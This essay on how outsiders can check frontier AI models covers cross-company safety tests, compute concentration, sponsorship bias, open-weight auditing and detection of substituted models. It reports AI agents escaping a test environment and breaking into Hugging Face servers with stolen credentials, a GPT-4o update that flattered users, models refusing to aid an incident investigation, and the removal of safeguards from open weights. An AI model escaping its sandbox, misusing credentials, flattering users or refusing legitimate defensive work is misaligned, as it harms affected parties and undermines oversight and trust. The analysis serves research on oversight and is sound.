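In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results, an exercise Anthropic lists as a pilot. According to OpenAI (2025), the two companies tested only publicly released models and relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI sent requests to Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and read their answers through a public interface, so it could not examine the models' weights or training data.

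OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They did worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models declined less often but made more false statements.

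Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any of the models it tested. o3 behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI said its reasoning models had also done well in its own tests. Anthropic's results give some support to that claim, because Anthropic is a competitor that wrote its own tests and had no reason to flatter OpenAI.

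The comparisons between the companies' models are less reliable. In one test, OpenAI took hostile prompts that people had found by attacking particular models and tried them on others. One of these other models could pass because it resisted attacks in general or merely because nobody had looked for its weak points. The automatic grader also made mistakes. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models were about level with o3 once OpenAI took those mistakes into account. OpenAI could find the mistakes by reading the answers, much as Weber's critics could find the time-zone error without knowing whether gravitational waves existed.

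OpenAI warned readers against drawing sweeping conclusions or treating the results as estimates of how often the models misbehave in real use. The reports also came out after OpenAI had replaced its tested models in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which limited what the exercise could do. Neither company examined how the other had built its models, whereas the reviewers from Los Alamos and Livermore could see each other's secrets.

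### Checks that do not need a second model

Outsiders can check many claims about how a model behaves by rerunning the same tests. They need the exact version the company tested, with the same settings and instructions. Once the company withdraws that version, they can no longer repeat the tests, just as physicists can't repeat CDF's measurement on the original collider, which has shut down.

They can also check some outputs directly. Doboszewski and Elder describe a program that searched the Hubble Space Telescope's archive for asteroid trails. It found 2,487 possible new trails, and scientists who examined them confirmed 1,701. The scientists did not need to retrain the program or understand its weights. This showed that about two-thirds of its finds were real. To estimate how many trails it had missed, they would have had to search a sample of the images it had not flagged.

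Claims about a training method are harder to check, but researchers can try the method on smaller models, as they did with R1. If the weights are published, they can also run further tests on the model itself.

None of this will establish what happened while a company was building its model. If a company says it kept a benchmark's questions out of the training data, a suspiciously high score may raise doubts, but only checking the data can settle the matter. Outside checks also can't establish how many versions the company tested before choosing one to release. Even if someone could afford to train the model again, doing so would not answer either question, though the company's own records might.

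## What happens to independent checking when a few companies build the strongest models?

Only a handful of companies hold such records for the strongest AI models. They also employ many of the people who could interpret the records, and they use much of the computing power a critic would need. These conditions can weaken independent checking even if nobody lies.

### How few developers there are

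Companies now produce over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*. According to Fudan University's summary of the survey, 80 of the 95 notable models released in 2025 came without their training code, and only four were fully open source.

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) lists five developers as probably having the most computing power in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI. Their central estimates for the end of 2025, in Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total in operation at the equivalent of roughly 16 million H100s, so the five used about 38%. That assumes new chips take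 three months to come into service. If they take six, the world total was nearer 12 million and the five used about half.

OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the world's computing power is likely to grow. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's tripled. If the two companies together had 20% of the total and their share grew by a third each year, it would reach 40% in about two and a half years.

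Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A university that wants to run a large experiment may therefore have to rent chips from a company that builds frontier models or supplies companies that do.

Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. The gap is wider for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had put that gap at four to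 seven months.

Leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released. When OpenAI announced in July 2025 that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, it said it would not release a model that good at mathematics for many months. Staff can use such a model long before anyone outside the company can test it, so the models the public can examine are more than four months behind the best that exist.

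### What the companies disclose

Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have scored AI companies' openness since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, which gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough. The indicators cover how the company obtained its training data and computing power, what the model is and how the company tested it, and how people use it. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. They asked each for a report, gathered the information themselves for six that did not supply one, and let companies respond to their scores.

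The average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes images, scored 14. The five developers with the most computing power averaged only 33:

| Developer | Computing power, end of 2025 (millions of H100s) | 90% range | Transparency score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 41 (Google) |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 46 |
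| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 31 |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 14 (as xAI) |

The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. It is hard to say how much of the fall reflects greater secrecy, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the indicators, made several of them harder to satisfy, and scored a different set of companies.

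Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, one of the higher scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. OpenAI, Google and four other companies earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, which is the worst gap for anyone trying to judge a model's test results. The index also measures only whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is true.

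### Fewer critics, and critics who need permission

Companies have hired a growing share of the people who could judge their work. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. The transparency index lost one of its lead authors, Kevin Klyman, to Google in October 2025. The team had already finalised the scores, and a colleague reviewed his contributions. People who move to a company often learn more about frontier models, but they usually have to keep what they learn confidential.

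Critics outside the companies often need the companies' cooperation. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users only a few days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model that researchers had used in about a hundred papers. Nobody could have repeated those experiments without it. After researchers objected, OpenAI kept Codex available to them through a special programme, which it was not obliged to do.

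Assessors usually need a private contract to test a model more deeply than the public can. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers can substantially influence when such an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. Readers may not learn that a company softened or withheld a bad result.

Medicine shows how much selective publication can distort a literature. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared published trials of 12 antidepressants with the records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials in its records positive, and all but one of those were published. Of the other 36, companies or researchers left 22 unpublished and presented 11 as if they were positive. A doctor who read the journals would have seen positive results in 48 of 51 trials, or 94%, when by the FDA's assessment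 only 51% of all the trials were positive.

Turner's team could discover this because drug companies have to report to the FDA the trials they run to support a new drug. AI companies have no comparable duty to report every test of a new model, so nobody can calculate the same two percentages for them.

### How honest researchers can produce a biased field

A sponsor can distort research without hiding or falsifying anything. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, a 2017 paper by the philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, shows how with a computer model in which honest scientists try to find out which of two treatments is better. Their methods differ, and some happen to favour the sponsor's product. The sponsor funds the scientists who use those methods, which lets them do more experiments. Because the profession rewards productivity, newcomers tend to adopt the methods of the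 productive scientists, and over time the whole community drifts towards the sponsor's preferred answer.

Their historical example is about drugs for irregular heartbeats. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers disagreed about whether it was enough to show that a drug suppressed extra heartbeats after a heart attack, or they had to show that it kept patients alive. Companies funded researchers who studied the heartbeats, who sincerely believed in their method and were right that the drugs suppressed extra beats. But in 1989 a large publicly funded trial found that two of the drugs were killing people. In the full results, 63 of 755 patients who took them had died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo.

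A simplified example shows how quickly selection can work. Suppose a company's AI model has a serious fault and 100 research groups study models of this kind. Half use a quick test that finds the fault 20% of the time, and half use a thorough test that finds it 80% of the time. Each group normally publishes one study per generation and always reports its result honestly. The company then funds the groups that use the quick test, so that each publishes two studies. In the next generation, groups choose each method in proportion to its share of published studies.

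| Generation | Groups using the quick test | Studies using the quick test | Studies that find the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before funding | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 40% |
| 2 | 67% | 80% | 32% |
| 3 | 80% | 89% | 27% |

The ratio of quick to thorough studies doubles each time, so the proportion of studies that find the fault keeps falling towards 20%. Nobody has changed a result, and the company need not intend to mislead anyone, since it may think the quick test is better.

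The example assumes that newcomers copy whatever is common, that readers give every study equal weight, and that the fault never shows up in use. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. Readers who knew how often each test missed faults would trust the thorough one, even if few groups used it. An accident could also discredit the quick test, as the 1989 trial discredited studying heartbeats alone. But doctors had already prescribed the drugs widely by the time of that trial.

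Holman and Bruner also found that independent funding can make the bias worse if it goes to the most productive researchers. In the first generation of the example, a public agency that shared out grants by number of publications would give two-thirds of its money to groups using the quick test. To counteract the company, the agency would have to deliberately support other methods.

### What is known about sponsorship

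A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 studies of sponsorship in drug and device research. Company-sponsored trials were 27% more likely than others to report that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. A reader who checked only for sloppy methods would have missed this difference, because the sponsored trials did not look worse by standard measures of quality and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment.

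Some of that difference may be innocent, since companies can choose to test their most promising products. That explanation is weaker when a trial compares two companies' products directly. In 2006, Stephan Heres and colleagues reported that 90% of company-sponsored trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with one another favoured the sponsor's drug. As their title put it, olanzapine beat risperidone, risperidone beat quetiapine and quetiapine beat olanzapine. Sponsors could influence the result through ordinary choices, such as the dose of the rival drug.

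There is less evidence about AI research. In 2021, Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla examined the funding of computer science professors at four leading North American universities and found that large technology companies had directly funded about half of those whose funding could be traced. Gnewuch and colleagues (2025) studied about 50,000 papers from leading AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020, and industry-funded papers were about three times as likely to be highly cited as papers with other funding. Citations can reflect quality, but the industrial selection model also depends on this kind of influence.

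Companies appear to affect which questions get attention. Ilan Strauss and colleagues (2025) compared 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from five leading companies and six universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release. They paid less attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias. The study also found little work on addictive features or on uses in health care and finance.

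None of these studies shows that company funding makes researchers judge a company's models more favorably. Showing this would require comparing how funded and unfunded researchers judge the same models, as medical reviewers have done for drugs.

### Many users of one model

Concentration also affects how likely users are to notice a fault. Suppose ten hospitals use ten unrelated models to read scans, and each model has a 5% chance of a hidden fault. At least one model is almost certainly sound, so the hospitals can find a faulty one by comparing results. If they all use the same model, the expected number of hospitals with a faulty model is unchanged, but there is a 5% chance that all ten have the same fault, and comparing results would not reveal it.

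OpenAI alone serves around a billion people, so one decision can affect many users at once. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's main model at the time, and the new version began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI later said that its standard tests and a trial with some users had looked good, although a few expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. It released the update anyway, then withdrew it within days after users complained.

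This episode also shows an advantage of a single supplier, because OpenAI could correct the fault for everyone at once. But the fault was flattery, which users could recognise. They would have had far more trouble noticing if a model had become slightly worse at reading a contract or a scan.

### Dissent inside a company

When outsiders cannot see the evidence, employees may be the only people who can contradict a company's account, but they have much to lose by doing so. In May 2024 *Vox* revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to disparage the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and dropped the requirement.

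A more serious dispute followed OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

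OpenAI said its own inquiry had found that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Sources told The Wall Street Journal that the information had gone to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026).

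The researchers replied on 8 October with a four-page public letter. They denied wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's newest model to the press. They feared that the company might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. They urged it to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company.

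Their accounts of why they lost their jobs differ. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says she had received access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT had not done so. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The letter says he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

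OpenAI disputes this version. On 9 October it said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its rules on information, but did not connect the firings with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

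The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not said what information it believes the three mishandled, and the three have an obvious interest in their own account. A company is entitled to enforce confidentiality, and it may be unable to describe a breach without repeating it. But whoever is right, other employees who do not know what their colleagues allegedly did wrong may tell evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce that risk without revealing secrets by publishing its rules on what staff may share with evaluators.

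Since January 2026, California has barred large AI developers from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. This protection does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR. Ray Kidder, the Livermore designer who thought nuclear tests unnecessary, was in a stronger position because members of Congress had asked for his opinion and could insist on hearing it.

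### What works in the other direction

Competition gives companies a reason to look for one another's faults, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's models in 2025. If rival sponsors support different research methods, their influence may partly cancel out, much as the antipsychotic trials contradicted one another. But competition helps only where the companies' interests conflict. If every frontier model has the same weakness, no leading company gains much by funding a method that would expose it.

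Large companies can also afford better tests than small ones. A firm that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training can pay specialists to attack a model for months before release, and its reputation suffers if they miss something. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and brought in METR. A small developer might not have had the money or public attention to do the same.

Business customers may be able to demand information that individual users cannot. On the transparency index, companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they built their models. But this group includes only IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon, and the first three are not among the leading frontier developers.

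Some secrecy protects the public. Brundage and colleagues want much stricter outside scrutiny, but accept that companies have good reason to keep many safety and security details confidential. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, could turn published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for about $1,000 each. A company that published every weakness it found in its own safeguards could help attackers in the same way.

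Two competitors can be enough for useful criticism. Los Alamos and Livermore criticized each other's work effectively, but they could see each other's secrets and the government could order a review. Frontier AI already has more than two developers, but adding another would do little to improve checking if its experts could see only what the public can of the others' work.

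## What can outsiders establish from published weights?

When a company publishes a model, anyone can look for faults in it. How much they learn depends on what the company publishes, and on whether they only reproduce its results or also test what those results are based on. The 2020 release of an epidemic simulation shows the difference.

### The CovidSim release

In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London, led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, used CovidSim, a program whose code it had not yet published, to estimate the possible effects of COVID-19 in Britain. Its Report 9 suggested that up to half a million people could die if the government took no measures. Lockdown began soon afterwards, and commentators have cited the report as one of the main reasons.

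When the CovidSim code was released, software engineers called it "horrible" and "a buggy mess", according to Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020). John Carmack, a programmer who helped with the release, wrote in posts copied to a forum thread, *COVID-19 CovidSim Model*, that the program had previously been a single 15,000-line file developed over a decade.

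Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge researcher, then ran the program himself. The University of Cambridge reports that his output files were identical to Ferguson's and that his numbers were mostly within 5% of those in Report 9. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* explains that the numbers differed because the code now gave the same output whenever it ran with the same settings, the population data had changed slightly, and Eglen averaged ten runs where Report 9 had used one. His check was good evidence that the published numbers came from the program but no evidence that they were right, because he did not review the epidemiology.

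In 2021 another group tested how much the program's predictions depended on its 940 inputs. With help from CovidSim's developers, the researchers picked out the 19 important ones, chose a range for each, and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. In the first, the government switched strict measures on and off as intensive care units filled and emptied. Predicted deaths in this scenario varied about three times as much as the inputs did, in percentage terms. Report 9 had predicted 8,700 deaths, and the updated code predicted 9,500. The average of the new runs was almost double the updated figure, and some unlikely combinations of inputs gave five or six times as many deaths as Report 9. Three inputs accounted for about half the variation: how long people take to become infectious, how much social distancing reduces contact, and how soon sick people isolate.

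Even this wide range did not match the actual death count well. An Edinburgh team found in *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9* that CovidSim would have forecast the epidemic well with a higher starting value of R0, the average number of people each infected person infects at first. Imperial College London's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections* presents this work as a confirmation, which is too generous because the Edinburgh team already knew how the epidemic had gone when it identified the better value. But Ferguson's team had never claimed that its settings would match deaths in the coming months. Its main message was that Britain would need several measures at once.

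Researchers could test CovidSim this way because each input had a known meaning, which let experts suggest a plausible range for it. A neural network's weights don't come labelled with meanings, so outsiders need other ways to find out what the network's behaviour depends on. Most of these require more than the weights.

### Degrees of openness

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes access to AI models as a spectrum, from systems that only a company's own staff can use to releases that include weights, data and code. Four points on it matter most to outside critics:

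| What the developer provides | What an outsider can do | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Access through the company's interface | Send requests and study the answers, for as long as the company offers that version | Which version is answering, and what instructions or filters surround it |
| Weights | Repeat tests on a version that cannot change, examine its internals, train it further | What data the model learned from, and how its behaviour changed during training |
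| Weights and training code | Also look for errors in the code and try the method on other data | Which data produced a particular behaviour |
| Weights, code and data | Also retrain parts of the model and trace behaviour to training examples | Why the network computes what it does, and anything the developer left out, such as failed attempts |

Published weights give researchers a fixed version of a model, which is valuable in itself. When OpenAI withdrew Codex, researchers depended on the company to keep their experiments repeatable, but nobody can withdraw weights that a researcher has already downloaded. Training code is less useful without the training data. Researchers can use it to test whether a method works, but not to find out what data the company used.

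### Following a fault back through training

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit known as Ai2, publishes nearly everything about its Olmo models. Its newest release, from 30 November 2026, is five small models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights each. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, they come with the training data, the code, the test results and 1,707 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The initial training of the smallest model takes about a day on eight chips, so a university could repeat it. Training the largest takes about a week on 128 chips.

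Researchers have had more time to study Olmo 3, which Ai2 released in November 2025 in versions with 7 and 32 billion weights. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, Ai2 also released the model's data, code, checkpoints and training logs. Developers first train such a model to predict text, then to imitate good answers to requests, and then to favour the better of two answers. Olmo 3's last stage rewarded it for correct solutions to problems a program can check.

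Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used the checkpoints to find out where sycophancy comes from. This is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Researchers have usually blamed the third stage, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Yang and colleagues ran three tests on every major checkpoint of three models. These are the results for the 7-billion version of Olmo 3, as percentages of sycophantic answers:

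| Test | After text prediction | After imitating answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Flatters the user when giving advice | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training, which added only two to four points on each test. Across all three models, preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The researchers conclude that developers' choice of data in the earlier stages matters more than users' preferences. But the earlier stages don't explain all of the sycophancy, since Olmo 3's opinion score rose by almost 12 points in the last stage.

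The study still had to rely on OpenAI's closed models to grade the answers. It also could not examine all the text used to train Tülu 3, another of the three models, because Ai2 had built it on Meta's Llama 3.1, whose original training text is not public.

Researchers who have the training data can look for the examples responsible for a model's behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, did this with Dolci, the set of better and worse answers that Ai2 used for Olmo 3's preference training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team used tools that pick out recognisable concepts in a network's internal activity. The team tested which concepts appeared more often with the preferred answers than with the rejected ones, and treated these as predictions of what a model would learn.

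Preference training had improved Olmo's general abilities but made it more likely to help with harmful requests, for example when a user presented them as fiction. Ai2 reports that Goodfire traced part of the change to examples in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one did not. Goodfire's method also found that Olmo had become more likely to write fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish, a change nobody would have thought to test for.

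To test whether they could undo such effects, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as overconfidence in 5% of another model's training examples. The model picked up the traits, and the team's changes to the training greatly reduced them, although deleting the relevant words worked less well for traits spread throughout an answer. Ai2 has an interest in success stories about its releases, but other researchers have the data and can repeat the work.

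Tracing a model's abilities to its training data is harder than tracing faults in a small dataset. Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty at Georgia Tech wanted to know which of Olmo 3's 1.26 billion training documents had helped it reason about people's feelings and intentions. They sampled about 5.68 million, less than half a percent, and estimated each one's influence on the model's answers to a set of test questions. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* reports that stories, conversations and other writing about people had unusually large influence. When the researchers made the model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents, its score fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. This supports their finding that some kinds of documents matter more, but it does not show which documents produced a particular answer.

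Few developers can afford to give so much away. According to *Open by design* (Ai2, 2026), the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia awarded Ai2 $152 million to build open AI for science.

### What the weights leave out

In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open-weight model in the world. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls the model open source, but explains that for AI models the term mainly means open weights. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* gives an earlier Kimi model as an example of this partial openness, where developers keep their data and training process private.

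An outsider with enough computing power can run Kimi K3.1 Pro through the same three sycophancy tests, examine its internal activity and retrain it to flatter less. But without earlier checkpoints from Moonshot, the outsider could fill in only the last column of a table like the one for Olmo 3. If the final score were 90%, nobody outside the company could tell which training stage had produced it. Outsiders also cannot tell from the weights how many versions Moonshot tried, or whether the training data included benchmark questions.

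The weights alone do not determine how a product will behave. A company that offers a model as a service usually adds a system prompt, and may add filters, a search engine or other tools. *AgentProv* (2026) found that system prompts change a model's text so much that some tests wrongly indicate that a service is running a different model from the one it claims to run. So a hospital that tests the published weights and then buys a service built on them has not tested the product its doctors will use.

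Size is another obstacle. Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion weights, about a thousand times as many as the largest Olmicro model. At one byte per weight, K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes. Even Moonshot ran short of computing power and stopped accepting subscribers three days after it unveiled K3. In *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Krywko (2026) suggests that publishing the weights made commercial sense because other companies could then run the model on their own machines. Outside critics also benefit, but they cannot expect Moonshot to publish data that would help only them.

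### Does a service run the model it names?

Published weights let outsiders check whether a company that sells access to a model has secretly substituted a cheaper one to save money. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a reseller that charged the official price for GPT-5, but whose answers had the statistical fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from commercial services with answers from the weights Meta had published for four Llama models, and found that 11 of 31 services produced measurably different text. Customers of those 11 services were not getting quite the model Meta had released. This need not mean fraud, because a service may have compressed the weights to save memory or added a watermark.

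*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate substitution from ordinary differences in settings. A language model gives every possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability. The tester runs each answer from the service through the published weights and measures how surprising its words are to the model that supposedly wrote them. The surprise of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely words count for more. The score for an answer is

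z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Suppose a model's own answers to a question have an average surprise of 40 and a standard deviation of 5. An answer with a surprise of 58 is 3.6 standard deviations above that average, which would be very unusual if the model had written it.

Honest services often change settings that make all their answers more or less predictable. The tester therefore finds the setting that brings the batch's average score closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. The service fails if it has more of these answers than the real model produces under a range of normal settings.

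A test with 200 requests cost less than 16 cents, plus a few minutes on one chip. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a cheaper model wrote a tenth of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 comparisons. But in one comparison, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform. The test never detected it when it wrote a tenth of the answers, even with 400 requests.

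This method needs the weights, so nobody outside the company can use it on a closed model. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's official service. They repeatedly ask both to make a trivial choice, such as a number or a colour. Models differ in which answers they give most often, so the pattern of choices helps identify them. An audit takes 250 requests, which cost at most five cents for the models they priced. The audit cannot distinguish a substituted model from a changed system prompt or an added tool, and a dishonest reseller could recognise the odd questions and send only those to the real model.

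This approach also assumes that the developer runs the official service honestly. A customer can use it to catch a dishonest reseller of GPT-5, but not to find out whether OpenAI itself is running the version it tested for safety. Published weights give the customer a standard of comparison that the developer cannot later change.

### What publication costs

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out. Users can keep their copies indefinitely, even if the developer later finds a fault.

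The same access that makes open weights useful to critics also lets outsiders remove a model's safeguards. Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can switch off the filters that came with it, and a little further training can undo its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developers and hobbyists have already published thousands of models altered in this way. The original developer cannot see how people use these copies or trace a harmful use to its source, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

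According to the framework, few people have the hardware and expertise to run and retrain the largest open-weight models, so the risk from them is concentrated among well-resourced groups. This limits the danger to some extent, but unfortunately the ability to check the models from outside is concentrated among the same groups.

Developers sometimes argue that a release adds little risk because similar models are already available. In August 2025, OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge that could be misused. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so withholding gpt-oss-120b would not have kept that knowledge from anyone. This argument cannot justify the first release of a model with a dangerous new ability, and it becomes easier to make after each release because more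 models are already available.

*Beyond the Binary* (February 2026) noted that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as evidence that they were safe. The warning was sensible, since by October the open-weight GLM 5.3 could develop attacks from Firefox fixes.

Defenders need capable models too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, some closed models refused to help with the investigation because of their safety restrictions. Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions, according to an industry alliance quoted in 字母榜's *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute over open models. The alliance's members include Nvidia and Microsoft, which favour open weights. The article also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's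 chief executive, says he has never sought a general ban on open models. He accepts that ordinary open models benefit the public, but thinks safeguards are hard to preserve once the strongest models are public. He wants safety tests for every powerful model, open or closed. Anthropic sells closed models, so both sides have money at stake.

Whether the benefits of publication outweigh the risks depends on the model's abilities as well as on what its developer publishes. Researchers can learn a great deal from the data and checkpoints of a model like Olmicro, while attackers gain little from them. Publishing the weights of a frontier model would help both groups, and nobody could reverse the decision. Giving auditors confidential access to frontier models could provide some of the same evidence at less risk.

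### From open models to closed ones

The models that outsiders can study most thoroughly are much smaller and weaker than the ones they most want to know about. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes in its second update that open and closed developers borrow each other's techniques, so findings about the smaller models can still be relevant. If preference data that reward harmful answers weakened Olmo's safeguards, similar data could do the same to a closed model trained similarly. Goodfire's result gives closed developers good reason to search their own data for such examples.

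It does not show how many the developer would find. Even the three open models that Yang and colleagues studied, each with 3 to 8 billion weights, differed. Between the imitation stage and the final model, the tendency to drop a correct answer rose by 7.4 points in Olmo 3 but fell by 5.2 in Tülu 3 and by 10.8 in SmolLM3. Someone who had studied only one of them could easily have been wrong about the other two, and even more easily about a model hundreds of times larger.

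Size affects some results more predictably than others. Ai2 fitted a trend line to the average test scores of its four smaller Olmicro models, and the line predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. But the largest model has only about twice as many weights as the next largest, and an average over many tests can follow a smooth trend while a particular fault appears or disappears. Small models also cannot reveal faults that depend on abilities they lack. For instance, a model that cannot find software flaws will not show how a stronger one might misuse that skill.

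Open models are therefore most useful for developing tests and suggesting where to look. A frontier company could use the published method to run the three sycophancy tests on its own saved checkpoints for a tiny fraction of what it spent on training. Outsiders can ask it to run them, but without access to the checkpoints they would have to trust the company's report of the result.

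## What must an outside evaluator be able to see?

AI companies let a few outside organisations test some of their models, often before release. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, says that outsiders can confirm a company's safety claims, bring independent methods and add expertise. Companies still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents companies publish about new models, and found that 68% were internal. The value of an outside test depends heavily on what the evaluator could see.

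### What a pass is worth

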